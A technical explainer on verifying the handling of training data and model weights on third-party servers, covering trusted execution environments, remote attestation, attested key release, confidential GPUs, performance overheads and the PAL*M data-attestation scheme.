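# Verifying How Training Data and Model Weights Are Handled on Computers You Do Not Control

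## What has to be verified, and who is not trusted

Owners of data or AI models often store and process them on computers that somebody else runs. Verification means establishing from the outside what such a computer did with the training data and with the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. The party that ran the computation and has to show what it did is the prover, and the party that checks the claim is the verifier. Some methods depend on processors that sign a statement about the software they run. Others depend on a record of the training run, which an auditor examines in part or in full. A third group uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

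### One server and four parties

*PrivDNN* (2026), a paper on using models without exposing them or their inputs, begins with a small regional hospital that wants a model to predict its patients' cancer categories. The hospital has too few patients to train its own model, and privacy law may keep it from sending raw records to a company that has one. The company spent heavily on data and computing to train its model and will not give the weights away. Suppose the two instead rent a server with graphics processors (GPUs) from a cloud provider and put both the records and the model on it, for example to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the hospital's cases. Neither has to trust the other with a copy, but both now have to keep their assets on a third party's machine.

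That third party is the host operator, who controls the server, its firmware, its operating system and its disks. *PAL*M* (2026) adopts a common threat model in which a hostile operator can read and alter all memory and every device outside the processor's protected area, including disks and other customers' virtual machines. The operator also creates the virtual machine that will run the hospital's job, so nobody should trust a new virtual machine until it has been checked.

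The hospital, which owns the data, fears that the operator or the company will read its patients' records. It also worries that it will not get what it paid for. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a client who supplies the dataset and the training settings, while the provider runs everything and never shows the weights. The client then has no direct way to tell whether the provider trained on the dataset at all.

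The company, which owns the model, fears that the operator will copy the weights, and it has some reason to fear the hospital too. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) assumes a client who follows the agreed procedure but tries to work out the weights from the messages it legitimately receives. The operator also takes a risk, because it accepts software from strangers. *Tyche* (2025), a design for isolating programs in the cloud, assumes that no party trusts any other and lets the cloud provider confirm that it still controls the machine's resources.

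The outside auditor may be a regulator, or a customer who will rely on the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a developer who trained on forbidden data has an incentive to name a different dataset, so the developer's own report may be false. The auditor is also a risk to the other parties, because a thorough audit can require access to records and weights that they want to keep secret.

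Papers also differ in how dishonest they assume these parties to be, which matters because a guarantee against a provider that only reads data may give no protection against one that tampers. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* treats the cloud provider as honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the agreed steps but reads whatever it can. Choi and colleagues assume a covert adversary, who lies only when the lie will probably go unnoticed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* assumes a provider that manipulates the training or the model's answers and tries to evade detection.

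One company can also hold several of the roles. A firm that fine-tunes its own model on its own servers is both model owner and host operator, so the hospital faces a single opponent with the powers of both. A developer that trains on its own data in its own building holds three of the roles, and the auditor is the only separate party.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Proof that data was handled properly can mean proof that the prover used the right data, that the declared program ran, that the prover added nothing undeclared, or that nobody copied anything out. Evidence for one of these claims can be useless for proving another.

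Choi and colleagues define what a procedure must do to verify the claim that the right data was used. With high probability, it must accept a truthful report of the dataset that produced the final weights, and reject any false dataset for which a prover could feasibly construct a supporting record. They concede that a check using much less compute than the training run will almost certainly miss a false report that differs from the truth in only a few data points, so they aim to catch lies about a substantial fraction of the data. Such a check might show that the company trained on the hospital's records as a body, but it would not show that one particular patient's record was among them.

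A provider can use the correct training records and still follow the wrong procedure. It could start from a smaller model than the contract specifies, or stop after one pass over the data instead of three. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the client therefore verifies the model and the training settings as well as the dataset.

Undeclared training data is harder to rule out, because the claim to verify is that none was used. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would hold training data, treats this as a separate task for the verifier. A developer could train on a privately scraped dataset, then on the trust's data, and still describe its use of the trust's data truthfully. To rule this out, the verifier needs a starting point and an account of the whole run, from the first weights to the last. *Trusting What You Cannot See* starts from the provider's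 published fingerprint of the base model. This establishes which weights the fine-tuning began with, but not how those weights were produced.

Copying differs from the other three because it leaves no trace in the result. A training run produces the same model whether or not somebody copied the patient files, so no record of the run can show that nobody did. The verifier can at best establish that the machine was in a state that prevented copying. In that state, the machine must both shut the operator out and stop the program inside from sending the data out. *Tyche* therefore puts an additional barrier around the software that runs the model, to stop that software from leaking a user's prompts.

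Proving one claim can undermine another. The most obvious check on training is re-execution, in which the verifier runs the recorded steps again and compares the results. This requires the data and the weights. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may have both and will keep them safe, and they leave confidentiality to later work. Re-executing everything would also take too much computing. They estimate that a government that did so would need as much for audits as all developers together use for training.

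### Where ordinary encryption stops

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a white paper from an industry body, distinguishes data at rest (in storage), data in transit (crossing a network) and data in use (during processing). Standard encryption protects data in storage and on the network. On an ordinary server it does not protect data in use, because the records and weights must be unencrypted in memory while the GPU computes with them. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US standards institute NIST, describes this as the gap left by encryption at rest and in transit. An operator who controls the hypervisor, the software that creates and runs virtual machines, can read or change that memory.

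Encryption also does not control what the machine computes. Even if records arrive without being read or altered, the machine may then run any program on them or not use them at all.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while it stays encrypted, would close the gap as far as secrecy goes. However, the Confidential Computing Consortium rates its computing speed as low and notes that on its own it cannot ensure that the machine carried out the correct operations.

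### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. It has the same length whether the file holds one patient record or a whole model, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. Changing a single weight in a model changes its hash, so if the company publishes the hash of its base model, anyone who later holds a file can hash it and compare the two to check whether it is the same model.

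A hash can also serve as a commitment, a published value that fixes hidden data so that nobody can change the data later without detection. The hospital could commit to its dataset before training begins and show the data only if a dispute arises. A hash alone doesn't hide easily guessed data well, because someone who suspects what a short record contains can hash the guess and compare the results. Hashing the data together with a secret random value prevents this. The date of the commitment also matters, because a prover who waits until training is over can commit to a false account of the data it used.

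With a single hash over a large dataset, checking any part of it means hashing all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) uses one for public logs of website certificates and defines it as a binary tree in which every node above the bottom row is a hash of its children. With four batches of training data, the prover hashes each batch to get h1, h2, h3 and h4, hashes these in pairs to get h12 and h34, and then hashes h12 and h34 together to get the Merkle root, which commits to all four batches in their order. To show that batch 3 belongs to the list, the prover gives the verifier the batch, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes the batch to get h3, hashes h3 with h4 to get h34, hashes h12 with h34, and compares the result with the root.

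In symbols, writing || for joining two strings end to end, the definition for a data item d and for a node above two others is:

- leaf = HASH(0x00 || d)
- node = HASH(0x01 || left || right)

The different first bytes keep anyone from passing off a node in the middle of the tree as a piece of data.

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of batches it can cover and adds only one hash to the check. Twenty levels cover 1,048,576 batches, so the verifier can check one batch out of a million with about 20 hashes. At the common length of 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes in addition to the batch itself. The verifier can also use the tree to check that a longer list extends an earlier one without altering it, which is useful for a record that grows during training. For a list of n items, this check needs at most ⌈log2(n)⌉ + 1 hashes, or 21 for a million items.

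This shows the verifier that a batch is in the committed list, but not that the machine trained on it. The scheme also depends on everyone holding the same root. Laurie and colleagues warn that showing different clients different versions of a log can get around the audit, and a prover could try the same by giving the hospital one root and the regulator another.

### Trusted execution environments

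To connect these fingerprints to what a machine does, the verifier needs something on that machine that the operator does not control. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the host operator. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, with its own operating system, so ordinary software can run there with little change. The processor typically encrypts the protected memory and decrypts it only on the chip. For AI work, the protected area must also include the graphics processor, which is the purpose of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

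The Consortium defines a TEE as an environment that provides "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot view the data in use, alter that data, or alter the code. Outsiders include the host's operating system, its administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access. The Consortium chose the phrase "a level of assurance" because its stated goal is to make an attack by the operator no longer "economically or logically viable". It acknowledges that a state, for example, may weigh the costs differently.

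Its white paper counts some physical attacks, such as listening in on the connections between chips, among those that a TEE should address, though how well it does so varies with the chip. The paper excludes long, invasive attacks on the processor itself, tampering during manufacture, and denial of service, which an operator can always cause by switching the server off. The secrecy of the data also depends on the assumption that the operator can learn nothing useful from indirect traces such as power consumption or running time.

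### Remote attestation, step by step

A TEE by itself does not help a remote customer. As Mike Bursell, the Consortium's executive director, explains in a talk (Bursell, in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*), the customer can ask the operator whether the job is running in a TEE, but the customer wanted a TEE because they could not rely on the operator's word. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a description of what it is running so that a remote verifier can check it. "Attestation" also has other, looser meanings, as in RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, which applies it to assurances about a model's fairness or performance.

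The Consortium and *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describe much the same exchange. For the hospital, it would go as follows.

1. The hospital, as verifier, opens a secure connection to the virtual machine and sends a challenge, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
2. The hardware takes the measurement, a hash of the software and settings in the TEE. For a confidential virtual machine this can cover the firmware, the program that starts the operating system, the operating system and the application. In a layered design each layer measures the next one before starting it.
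3. The hardware signs the measurement together with the challenge. The signed statement is the quote. Because it includes the hospital's number, the operator cannot pass off an old quote as a new one.
4. The hospital checks the signature through a chain of certificates. A certificate from the manufacturer vouches that the signing key exists only inside a genuine device, and the chain ends at a manufacturer's key that the hospital already holds. The hospital also checks that nobody has revoked a certificate along the way.
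5. The hospital compares the measurement with reference values, the hashes of software that it has decided to accept. If they match, it sends the patient records, or the key that decrypts them.

A hospital without the expertise to do the checking can rely on an attestation service, but it must then trust that service too. Either way, it trusts the manufacturer, including the factory step that put the signing key into the chip. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an attacker who obtains that key can forge quotes. An attacker who can edit the reference values can get altered software accepted with a genuine quote.

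A valid quote is good evidence that the declared program was in place. It also supports the claim that nobody copied anything out, so long as the isolation holds and the program itself sends nothing away. It contains nothing about the training data unless the program hashes the files it reads and has the result signed too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes such an addition for hospitals that pool their records, in which the finished model would come with an attestation of who contributed data and how the training went.

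Attestation evidence can be out of date. According to the Consortium, attestation establishes that the machine was in a trusted state when it generated the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues note that the state may change immediately afterwards, and that the values in a quote may be much older than the signature on it. This hardly matters for a single prediction, but fine-tuning can take days, and a quote from the first minute is weak evidence of the machine's state in the last.

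### Identity is not quality

Hashes and attestation quotes identify data and code, but they do not show that either is any good. A dataset full of wrong diagnoses has a valid hash, and the hardware will sign the measurement of a training program with a bug that writes patient names to a public log. Birkholz and colleagues write of verifying that a system is in a good state "(for some value of "good")", and whoever chose the reference values decided what counts as good. Somebody still has to read the program's source code and confirm that it compiles to the software with the accepted hash, and somebody who knows the patients has to check the records.

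## Releasing encrypted model weights only to attested hardware

An operator can keep using a server that fails attestation, so the check constrains the operator only if they need something that depends on passing it. In attested key release, they need a decryption key. The company puts its encrypted weights on the rented server, and a separate service, the key broker, gives the key only to a machine whose attestation quotes meet the company's conditions. The hospital can protect its records the same way, with its own key and conditions.

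### One deployment from start to finish

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* sets out a reference design for key release. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, sketches a similar one. The sequence below combines the two designs for the company's model and the hospital's records.

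1. The company encrypts the weights with a data key, and encrypts that key with a second key that never leaves a key management system. The encrypted weights can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The company signs a policy that lists the measurements it accepts and the hardware evidence it requires.
3. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine on a server with an NVIDIA GPU of the Hopper or Blackwell generation. The software image is not secret. It is a general-purpose loader that can decrypt and run many models, and it holds none of the company's secrets, because anyone with the image could extract them.
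4. A program inside the virtual machine gets a fresh challenge from the key broker and creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It then collects a quote from the CPU and a signed report from the GPU. The evidence covers the challenge and the public key.
5. The broker has an attestation service compare the evidence with the policy and the reference values. That service may pass the GPU's report on to NVIDIA's own verification service.
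6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only this virtual machine holds the private half, so somebody who merely relayed another machine's evidence should receive a message that they cannot open.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads them onto the GPU. The hospital makes its own check of the quote and then sends its records, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read them.

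The company then knows that, at the moment of release, its key went to software it had approved, running on hardware that the manufacturer vouches for.

The protection depends largely on who controls the key management system. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who takes over the company's administrator account could edit the policy and grant themselves access. The provider could also bypass the policy, which makes its service unsuitable if the provider is the party the company distrusts. Running the system on the company's own machine avoids both problems, but the company then has to protect the keys and check quotes correctly without the provider's help, which is difficult. A third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never exists outside it. Their white paper treats this as effectively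 mandatory for the top two of the five security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which are meant for models whose theft would be dangerous.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

The GPU holds the decrypted weights in its own memory, so a quote from the CPU is not enough. According to NVIDIA, each GPU has its own identity, based on a private signing key that is fused into the chip during manufacture and that no software, firmware or host system can read. The GPU uses this key to sign a report on its own state.

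The GPU's driver, which sends it commands and data, runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so the CPU's measurement can cover the driver. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, it and the driver negotiate session keys without revealing them to the host. They use these keys to encrypt traffic over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and GPU. The encryption uses AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also reveals tampering.

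The data still has to pass through memory the operator can read. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, describes a shared staging buffer. The sender encrypts or signs data before placing it there, and the receiver checks and decrypts it. The researchers dumped this buffer and decoded 1,588 types of command sent to the GPU. The contents of the commands were encrypted, but most of the metadata was in plain text. An operator who watches the buffer can therefore learn something about how the job is running, though this alone does not reveal the weights or the records.

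Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt this traffic among up to eight GPUs. Hopper GPUs do not support confidential computing for large training jobs, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog survey by elsiejang1. The survey also notes that the H100, the main Hopper chip, protects its memory with access controls rather than encryption.

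### What NVIDIA leaves to each party

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the remaining responsibilities among the parties to a deployment. In the hospital example they fall out as follows.

| Party | Others rely on it to | It should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Company (model owner) | define the approved software and protect its model | access to the hospital's infrastructure, data stores or logs |
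| Hospital (data owner) | decide which data may enter and what the service may log or keep | unencrypted weights or model keys |
| Host operator | keep the service available and launch it correctly | unencrypted weights, keys or decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | enforce the policy and keep an audit record | control of the host or virtual machine, by default |
| Supplier of the confidential computing software | implement the protections, provide verifiable measurements and issue patches | model keys, unless it runs the key service |

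NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a malicious software image from the model provider, vulnerable code inside the virtual machine, an application that logs what users send it, or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service. It says the design also does not protect against side-channel attacks, physical attacks, or an operator who switches the server off.

The first of these exclusions matters most to the hospital, because the company supplies the image and is one of the parties the hospital doesn't trust. NVIDIA suggests that the parties can usually agree on signed files, measurements, permitted network paths and logging rules without unrestricted review of each other's source code, though it says high-assurance deployments may need a source review or an outside audit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want a stricter rule, under which every party can audit the source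 code of the program that handles its assets inside the TEE. The stricter rule suits the hospital better, because a measurement does not show where a program sends patient records.

### What the service provider has to guarantee

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper covers inference, the use of a finished model, but not training or fine-tuning. Its requirements for the service provider would also apply to a training job, but they might not be enough.

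The provider must isolate the job's computation and memory in hardware, because privileged software could disable a software-only barrier. It must also guarantee that the hardware's signing key has not leaked and that the hardware measures the software correctly. It should also offer a way to restrict decryption to the TEE.

The paper treats limits on the provider's staff as an optional further guarantee. A provider could leave its management programs out of customers' virtual machines, or restrict the administrative controls that let staff copy or reconfigure a service. Outsiders can't easily check such promises. Amazon designed its Nitro System to keep its staff out altogether, and the white paper cites an outside review of that claim by the security firm NCC Group. Amazon both operates the service and makes the hardware that signs Nitro's quotes, so a customer who distrusts Amazon gains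 less from such a quote than from one signed by Intel or AMD.

Some accelerators, the chips that do the heavy computation for AI, have no TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback that attaches such an accelerator to the TEE on the CPU. Either the hardware lets only the TEE reach the accelerator, or the designers treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. They call this "not airtight" because data travels from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. A secure version would still need isolation and memory encryption on the accelerator, with its debugging functions disabled. Treating the whole virtual machine as the TEE also puts an entire operating system inside the protected area, which gives an attacker more software to exploit.

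### Which accelerators support it

elsiejang1 compared the main AI chips some time after December 2025, and only NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to have confidential computing on the chip itself. NVIDIA introduced it with the H100 in July 2023. The comparison relies on public documentation, and other vendors may have added support since.

AMD's Instinct GPUs can join a confidential virtual machine through an extension called SEV-TIO, which encrypts and authenticates the channel between the CPU's TEE and the GPU. This improves on the fallback above, where the link is unencrypted. The GPU still has no secure enclave of its own, so its protection depends on the CPU's TEE.

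Google's TPUs did not support confidential computing in October 2025, as a Google representative confirmed to elsiejang1 at a workshop. The seventh generation has secure boot and a built-in root of trust, but the public documentation mentions no on-chip hardware memory encryption. Google does rent out NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing through its cloud. elsiejang1 also found no equivalent of NVIDIA's on-chip protection for Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. Amazon can withhold a decryption key until it has verified the software on the server, but its TEE, Nitro Enclaves, has historically covered only the CPU.

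These gaps affect developers that use a mixture of chips. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Trainium, Inferentia, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. Requiring GPU attestation before releasing the weights would exclude much of that hardware, but dropping the requirement would limit the weights' protection to what the least secure chip provides.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Each of these deployments needs a policy that the parties can agree on and a broker can enforce. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open format for such policies, the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for model builders whose customers insist on running the model on their own infrastructure, where the builder has a contract but no technical way to enforce it.

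Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the manifest format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies one set of weights and lists the approved measurements and the platform evidence that the builder requires. The builder and a custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign it. The manifest that the broker enforces must be set before a request arrives. Otherwise an attacker could write a more lenient one, sign it with their own keys and submit it with the request.

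Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone other than the model owner runs the key service, and only software policies protect it, that party can technically decrypt the weights. A customer acting as its own key custodian could therefore decrypt them, unless the key service ran in attested hardware.

OPAQUE supplies 91 conformance checks with the format, covering manifest signatures, the decision whether to release a key, key handling while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* lists 32 checks at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. All 91 pass, but they test the protocol's logic on synthetic evidence, with made-up certificates in place of the manufacturers', and do not cryptographically verify GPU evidence. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not an independent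 certification.

The public demonstration is even more limited. It runs the broker and the workload as one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key, no weights and no TEE. Siddique submitted one request with an approved measurement and one with a measurement missing from the manifest. The broker released the key for the first and refused the second. This is useful evidence that the software makes the right decision when it receives honest inputs, but it does not test attacks on those inputs, which a dishonest operator would attempt.

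OPAQUE, describing its own product, also says that it ran the key exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Help Net Security adds that a builder would need to run a further test on the machine it plans to use, and that checking a signature cannot reveal whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from a chip. The TEE.fail attack is an example of this problem.

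### What it costs in speed

NVIDIA advertises confidential inference at "up to 98%" of normal speed. In NVIDIA's own tests of Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, confidential mode reduced throughput by between 1.0% and 7.5%. The loss was largest with short inputs and 128 simultaneous requests.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report their own measurements, made at the company Confidential.ai. On one server with eight B200 GPUs, they compared pairs of runs that used the same disks and models and differed only in whether confidential mode was on. With well-configured software, confidential mode reduced the throughput of a 229-billion-parameter model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, which broadly supports NVIDIA's claim. But with unmodified serving software, it reduced the throughput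 of a small model on a single GPU by 34% to 39%.

Most of that larger loss has nothing to do with the volume of encrypted data. The CPU hands work to the GPU in many small pieces, and in confidential mode every piece crosses an encrypted command channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission without protection and 15.7 with it, about 12 microseconds extra. In one common serving program, each step of generating text involved about 185 submissions:

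185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured delay added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling many submissions into one. Another part of the loss occurs because confidential mode makes the GPU wait while the CPU reads back each result, and a software patch lets the two overlap again. With both fixes, the loss on a single GPU fell below 1%.

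Figures for older hardware are less favourable. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays about 21% longer for Mistral-7B and 27% to 30% longer for Qwen3-30B-A3B. That study measured latency on different models, so the chip may not account for the whole gap.

Training slows down more because the GPUs must constantly exchange gradients, the corrections each has computed for the weights. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid report a slowdown of 10% to 13% for two models of a little over 40 billion parameters, and attribute all of it to encrypted traffic between GPUs. A ten-day fine-tuning job would take 11 to 11.5 days.

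An earlier study arrived at far worse numbers. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. They trace this to the number of encrypted messages. In the usual method of combining gradients, n GPUs pass data around a ring in 2(n − 1) rounds, and each GPU encrypts once and decrypts once per round. If a training step needs k such exchanges, the count is:

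cryptographic operations per GPU = 4 × k × (n − 1)

GPT-2-XL needed 142 exchanges per step, which gives 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations on four GPUs. The image model ResNet-50 needed five exchanges, or 60 operations. Sending gradients in fewer, larger batches cut the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to a factor of 3.03.

Lee and colleagues could not test NVIDIA's own encryption between GPUs because NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for it. They wrote their own GPU encryption code instead, which they had validated against a real H100 only for a single GPU. Anyone renting a Blackwell server today will therefore probably see overhead closer to Asad and Grunseid's 10% to 13%. Neither study measured training across several servers, so the overhead of confidential training at the scale of a frontier model is still unknown. Lee and colleagues note that gradients sent between servers would also have to pass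 through the TEEs on the CPUs, and they expect the CPUs' encryption to become the main bottleneck.

### After the key has been released

Once the virtual machine has the key, the protection of the weights depends on the program inside it. Siddique notes, for example, that if the approved application has a function for exporting the weights, the attested application has it too. The same is true of a function that logs patient records.

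If the company alone builds the image, the hospital cannot rule out that the company added something to the audited source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each party independently compiles the same source and compares the result with the published image. They also advise removing unnecessary third-party software from the image, because a flaw in that software can expose the weights.

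People also find flaws in software after it has been approved. An attacker could start an old, vulnerable version of the image, obtain the key with a genuine quote, and then break in. The broker therefore has to stop accepting a measurement as soon as somebody finds a serious flaw in the software it identifies.

The Weight Custody Manifest partly limits access that the broker has already granted. The running program must renew its authorization at set intervals, or else stop serving the model and wipe the key from memory. The program inside the virtual machine has to carry out these instructions itself, using a clock it can trust. Siddique concedes that a status change in the Python code cannot prove that the key has been wiped from memory.

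Revoking authorization blocks only future requests for the key. If the program has already exported the decrypted weights, that copy will still run. A stolen copy of the encrypted file is also a lasting risk, because the thief can keep it until the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher. Encrypting the weights again under a new key doesn't remove this risk, because the old key still opens the stolen file.

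## PAL*M: attesting which data trained a model when storage is untrusted

Attested key release lets the company decide which program gets its weights, but the hospital can't use it to check which records that program trained on. In property attestation, the program hashes its inputs and outputs, and the quote covers these hashes too. A verifier can then check that a model came from fine-tuning a specific base model on a specific dataset, without seeing the dataset or either model.

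Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) describe their system, *Laminator*, as the first framework of this kind for machine learning. It trains models inside an Intel SGX enclave, an older type of TEE that holds a single program. Whenever the program opens an input file, the framework copies the file into protected memory and hashes it as it does so, so that the program trains on exactly the bytes that were hashed. The resulting quote binds the training data to the finished model.

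Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to training time, but the workloads were small. Everything ran on a CPU, the largest model had 14.7 million parameters, and no dataset exceeded 100 MB. Training one text classifier with about two million parameters took 59 hours, of which hashing and signing took about 0.12 seconds. A large language model needs a GPU and far more data.

### The gap between checking and use

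The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, is over 800 GB, but the confidential virtual machine in the *PAL*M* prototype has 128 GB of memory. Training software usually memory-maps a dataset that doesn't fit in memory, so the file stays on disk and the operating system loads a record only when the program reads it. The program reads records in random order because a fixed order could bias the model.

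The host operator controls that disk. Suppose the program hashes the whole file, gets the value the hospital expects, and starts training. If the operator then replaces a few hundred records, the program reads the replacements, but the quote still contains the hash of the original file. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack, and an operator could use it to poison the model or leave out data that the contract requires.

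If the dataset fits in protected memory, the program can load it, hash it once and train on that copy, which the operator can't change. PAL*M was published in January 2026 by a team that includes three of Laminator's four authors. For larger datasets, it has the program read each record into protected memory, then hash that copy and train on it.

### A hash that ignores order

The program now has to combine a great many record hashes into one value that the verifier can predict. Hashing them in a chain would give a different result for every reading order, and the verifier doesn't know the random order. *PAL*M* therefore uses an incremental multiset hash. A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but repetitions count. For a multiset M, the hash is a product:

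MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b) mod q

Here b is each distinct item in the collection, M_b is the number of times b occurs, h turns an item into a number, and q is a large prime. "Mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. The program needs to store only the running product, which it multiplies by one more number for each record it reads.

For a toy example, let q be 101 and let three records have the hashes 7, 12 and 20.

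- Reading them in the order 1, 2, 3 gives 7 × 12 = 84, then 84 × 20 = 1,680, which leaves a remainder of 64.
- Reading them in the order 3, 1, 2 gives 20 × 7 = 140, which leaves 39, then 39 × 12 = 468, which again leaves 64.

If the operator alters record 2 so that its hash becomes 30, the result is 7 × 30 × 20 = 4,200, which leaves a remainder of 59. The verifier expects 64, so it rejects the result.

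One of the toy version's two weaknesses is that the operator can change the order of the records. When the program requests record 2, the operator can return record 3, and later return record 2 in place of record 3. The product is still 64, but the model trains on the data in a different order, which can affect properties such as fairness. PAL*M prevents this by joining each record to the requested position before hashing it. Record 3 in position 2 then has a different hash from record 3 in position 3, so the final product changes.

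The other weakness is the small prime. With only 100 possible results, an operator could make small changes to record 2 until it hashed to 12, which would take about 100 attempts. The prototype uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, and a prime of 2,048 bits. Finding two different collections with the same result should then be infeasible, because it would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, which no known method can do fast enough at that size. The researchers also prove that an operator who supplied a wrong record and still got the right final value would have found two such collections.

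The method requires the program to read every record exactly once, so a job that makes three passes over the data would need a separate hash for each pass. For jobs that use only part of a dataset, the researchers suggest a Merkle tree, which takes more work per record because each lookup involves a path through the tree.

### From record hashes to a signed quote

For the hospital's fine-tuning job, the procedure would go as follows.

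1. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine, and the hardware measures its software image.
2. Whoever orders the job sends the name of the operation, a challenge, and the inputs or their location. A verifier may examine the result much later, so the researchers recommend deriving the challenge from a timestamp.
3. The virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the GPU and obtains the GPU's signed report on its own state.
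4. The program loads and hashes the base model, the training settings and the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers. It then trains, updating the multiset hash with every record it reads.
5. When training ends, the program hashes the finished model.
6. The program passes the operation, the challenge and all the hashes to the processor, which adds the measurement of the virtual machine and protects the whole report against tampering. A separate Intel program, the quoting enclave, checks the report and signs it. This is the quote.
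7. The verifier makes the usual checks of the quote and the GPU's report, and then compares the dataset hash with the value it expects.

The hospital can compute the expected value from its own records. A regulator may have only an ordinary hash of the dataset, published by someone it trusts. In that case, the virtual machine can read the dataset once and attest that the ordinary hash and the multiset hash were computed from the same data. Training programs rarely use raw files, so another quote can show that a stated procedure converted the original dataset into the one used for training. The verifier follows this chain of quotes from the raw records to the finished model.

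A matching hash is strong evidence that the right data was used, because changing a single character of the data changes the hash. By contrast, Choi and colleagues conceded that checking a training record with little compute would probably miss a few false data points. The quote also helps to rule out undeclared data, if someone has read the program's source code and confirmed that it trains on nothing else. But the quote covers only this one job, so the base model's training data remains unknown unless earlier quotes describe it.

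A mismatch also appears only after the job has finished, when the computing time is already lost. The single hash does not show which record the operator changed.

### What the measurements cost

The researchers built the system on a server with Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100. The table gives their times for datasets that stay on disk, except for quantization (compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely), which uses no dataset. The last column compares the two times.

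| Operation | Without measurement | With measurement | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on BookCorpus | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 instructions | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5.1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 12.6% |
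| Chat sessions with Llama-3.1-8B, one quote per session | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |
| Preparing 1/100 of BookCorpus for training | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 60% |
| Calculating statistics on all of BookCorpus | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |

The abstract of *PAL*M* puts the overhead below 11% for common operations, but the paper's tables show 11.24% for the exam and 11.39% for the chat sessions. These percentages are shares of the longer, measured time, so they are lower than the ones above. Both columns give times from a machine already in confidential mode, so the overhead excludes any slowdown from confidential computing itself.

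Hashing a record takes between 2.3 and 2.6 milliseconds, whatever the program does with it. This is little compared with the 43 milliseconds GPT-2 needs to train on a record, but it accounts for most of the time when calculating statistics, which takes less than 4 milliseconds per record. At 2.4 milliseconds each, hashing 100,000 patient records would add four minutes to every pass. Keeping the dataset in protected memory avoids nearly all of this added time, and the GPT-2 run then took only about three seconds longer.

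Attesting answers one at a time is much slower. With Llama-3.1-8B it increased the time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mostly because the program had to hash the whole model first. To reduce the time spent on signing, Duddu and colleagues suggest that the program create a signing key when it starts, have the hardware attest that key once, and then sign each answer itself. For their smallest model, this cut the extra time per answer from about 30 milliseconds to less than one.

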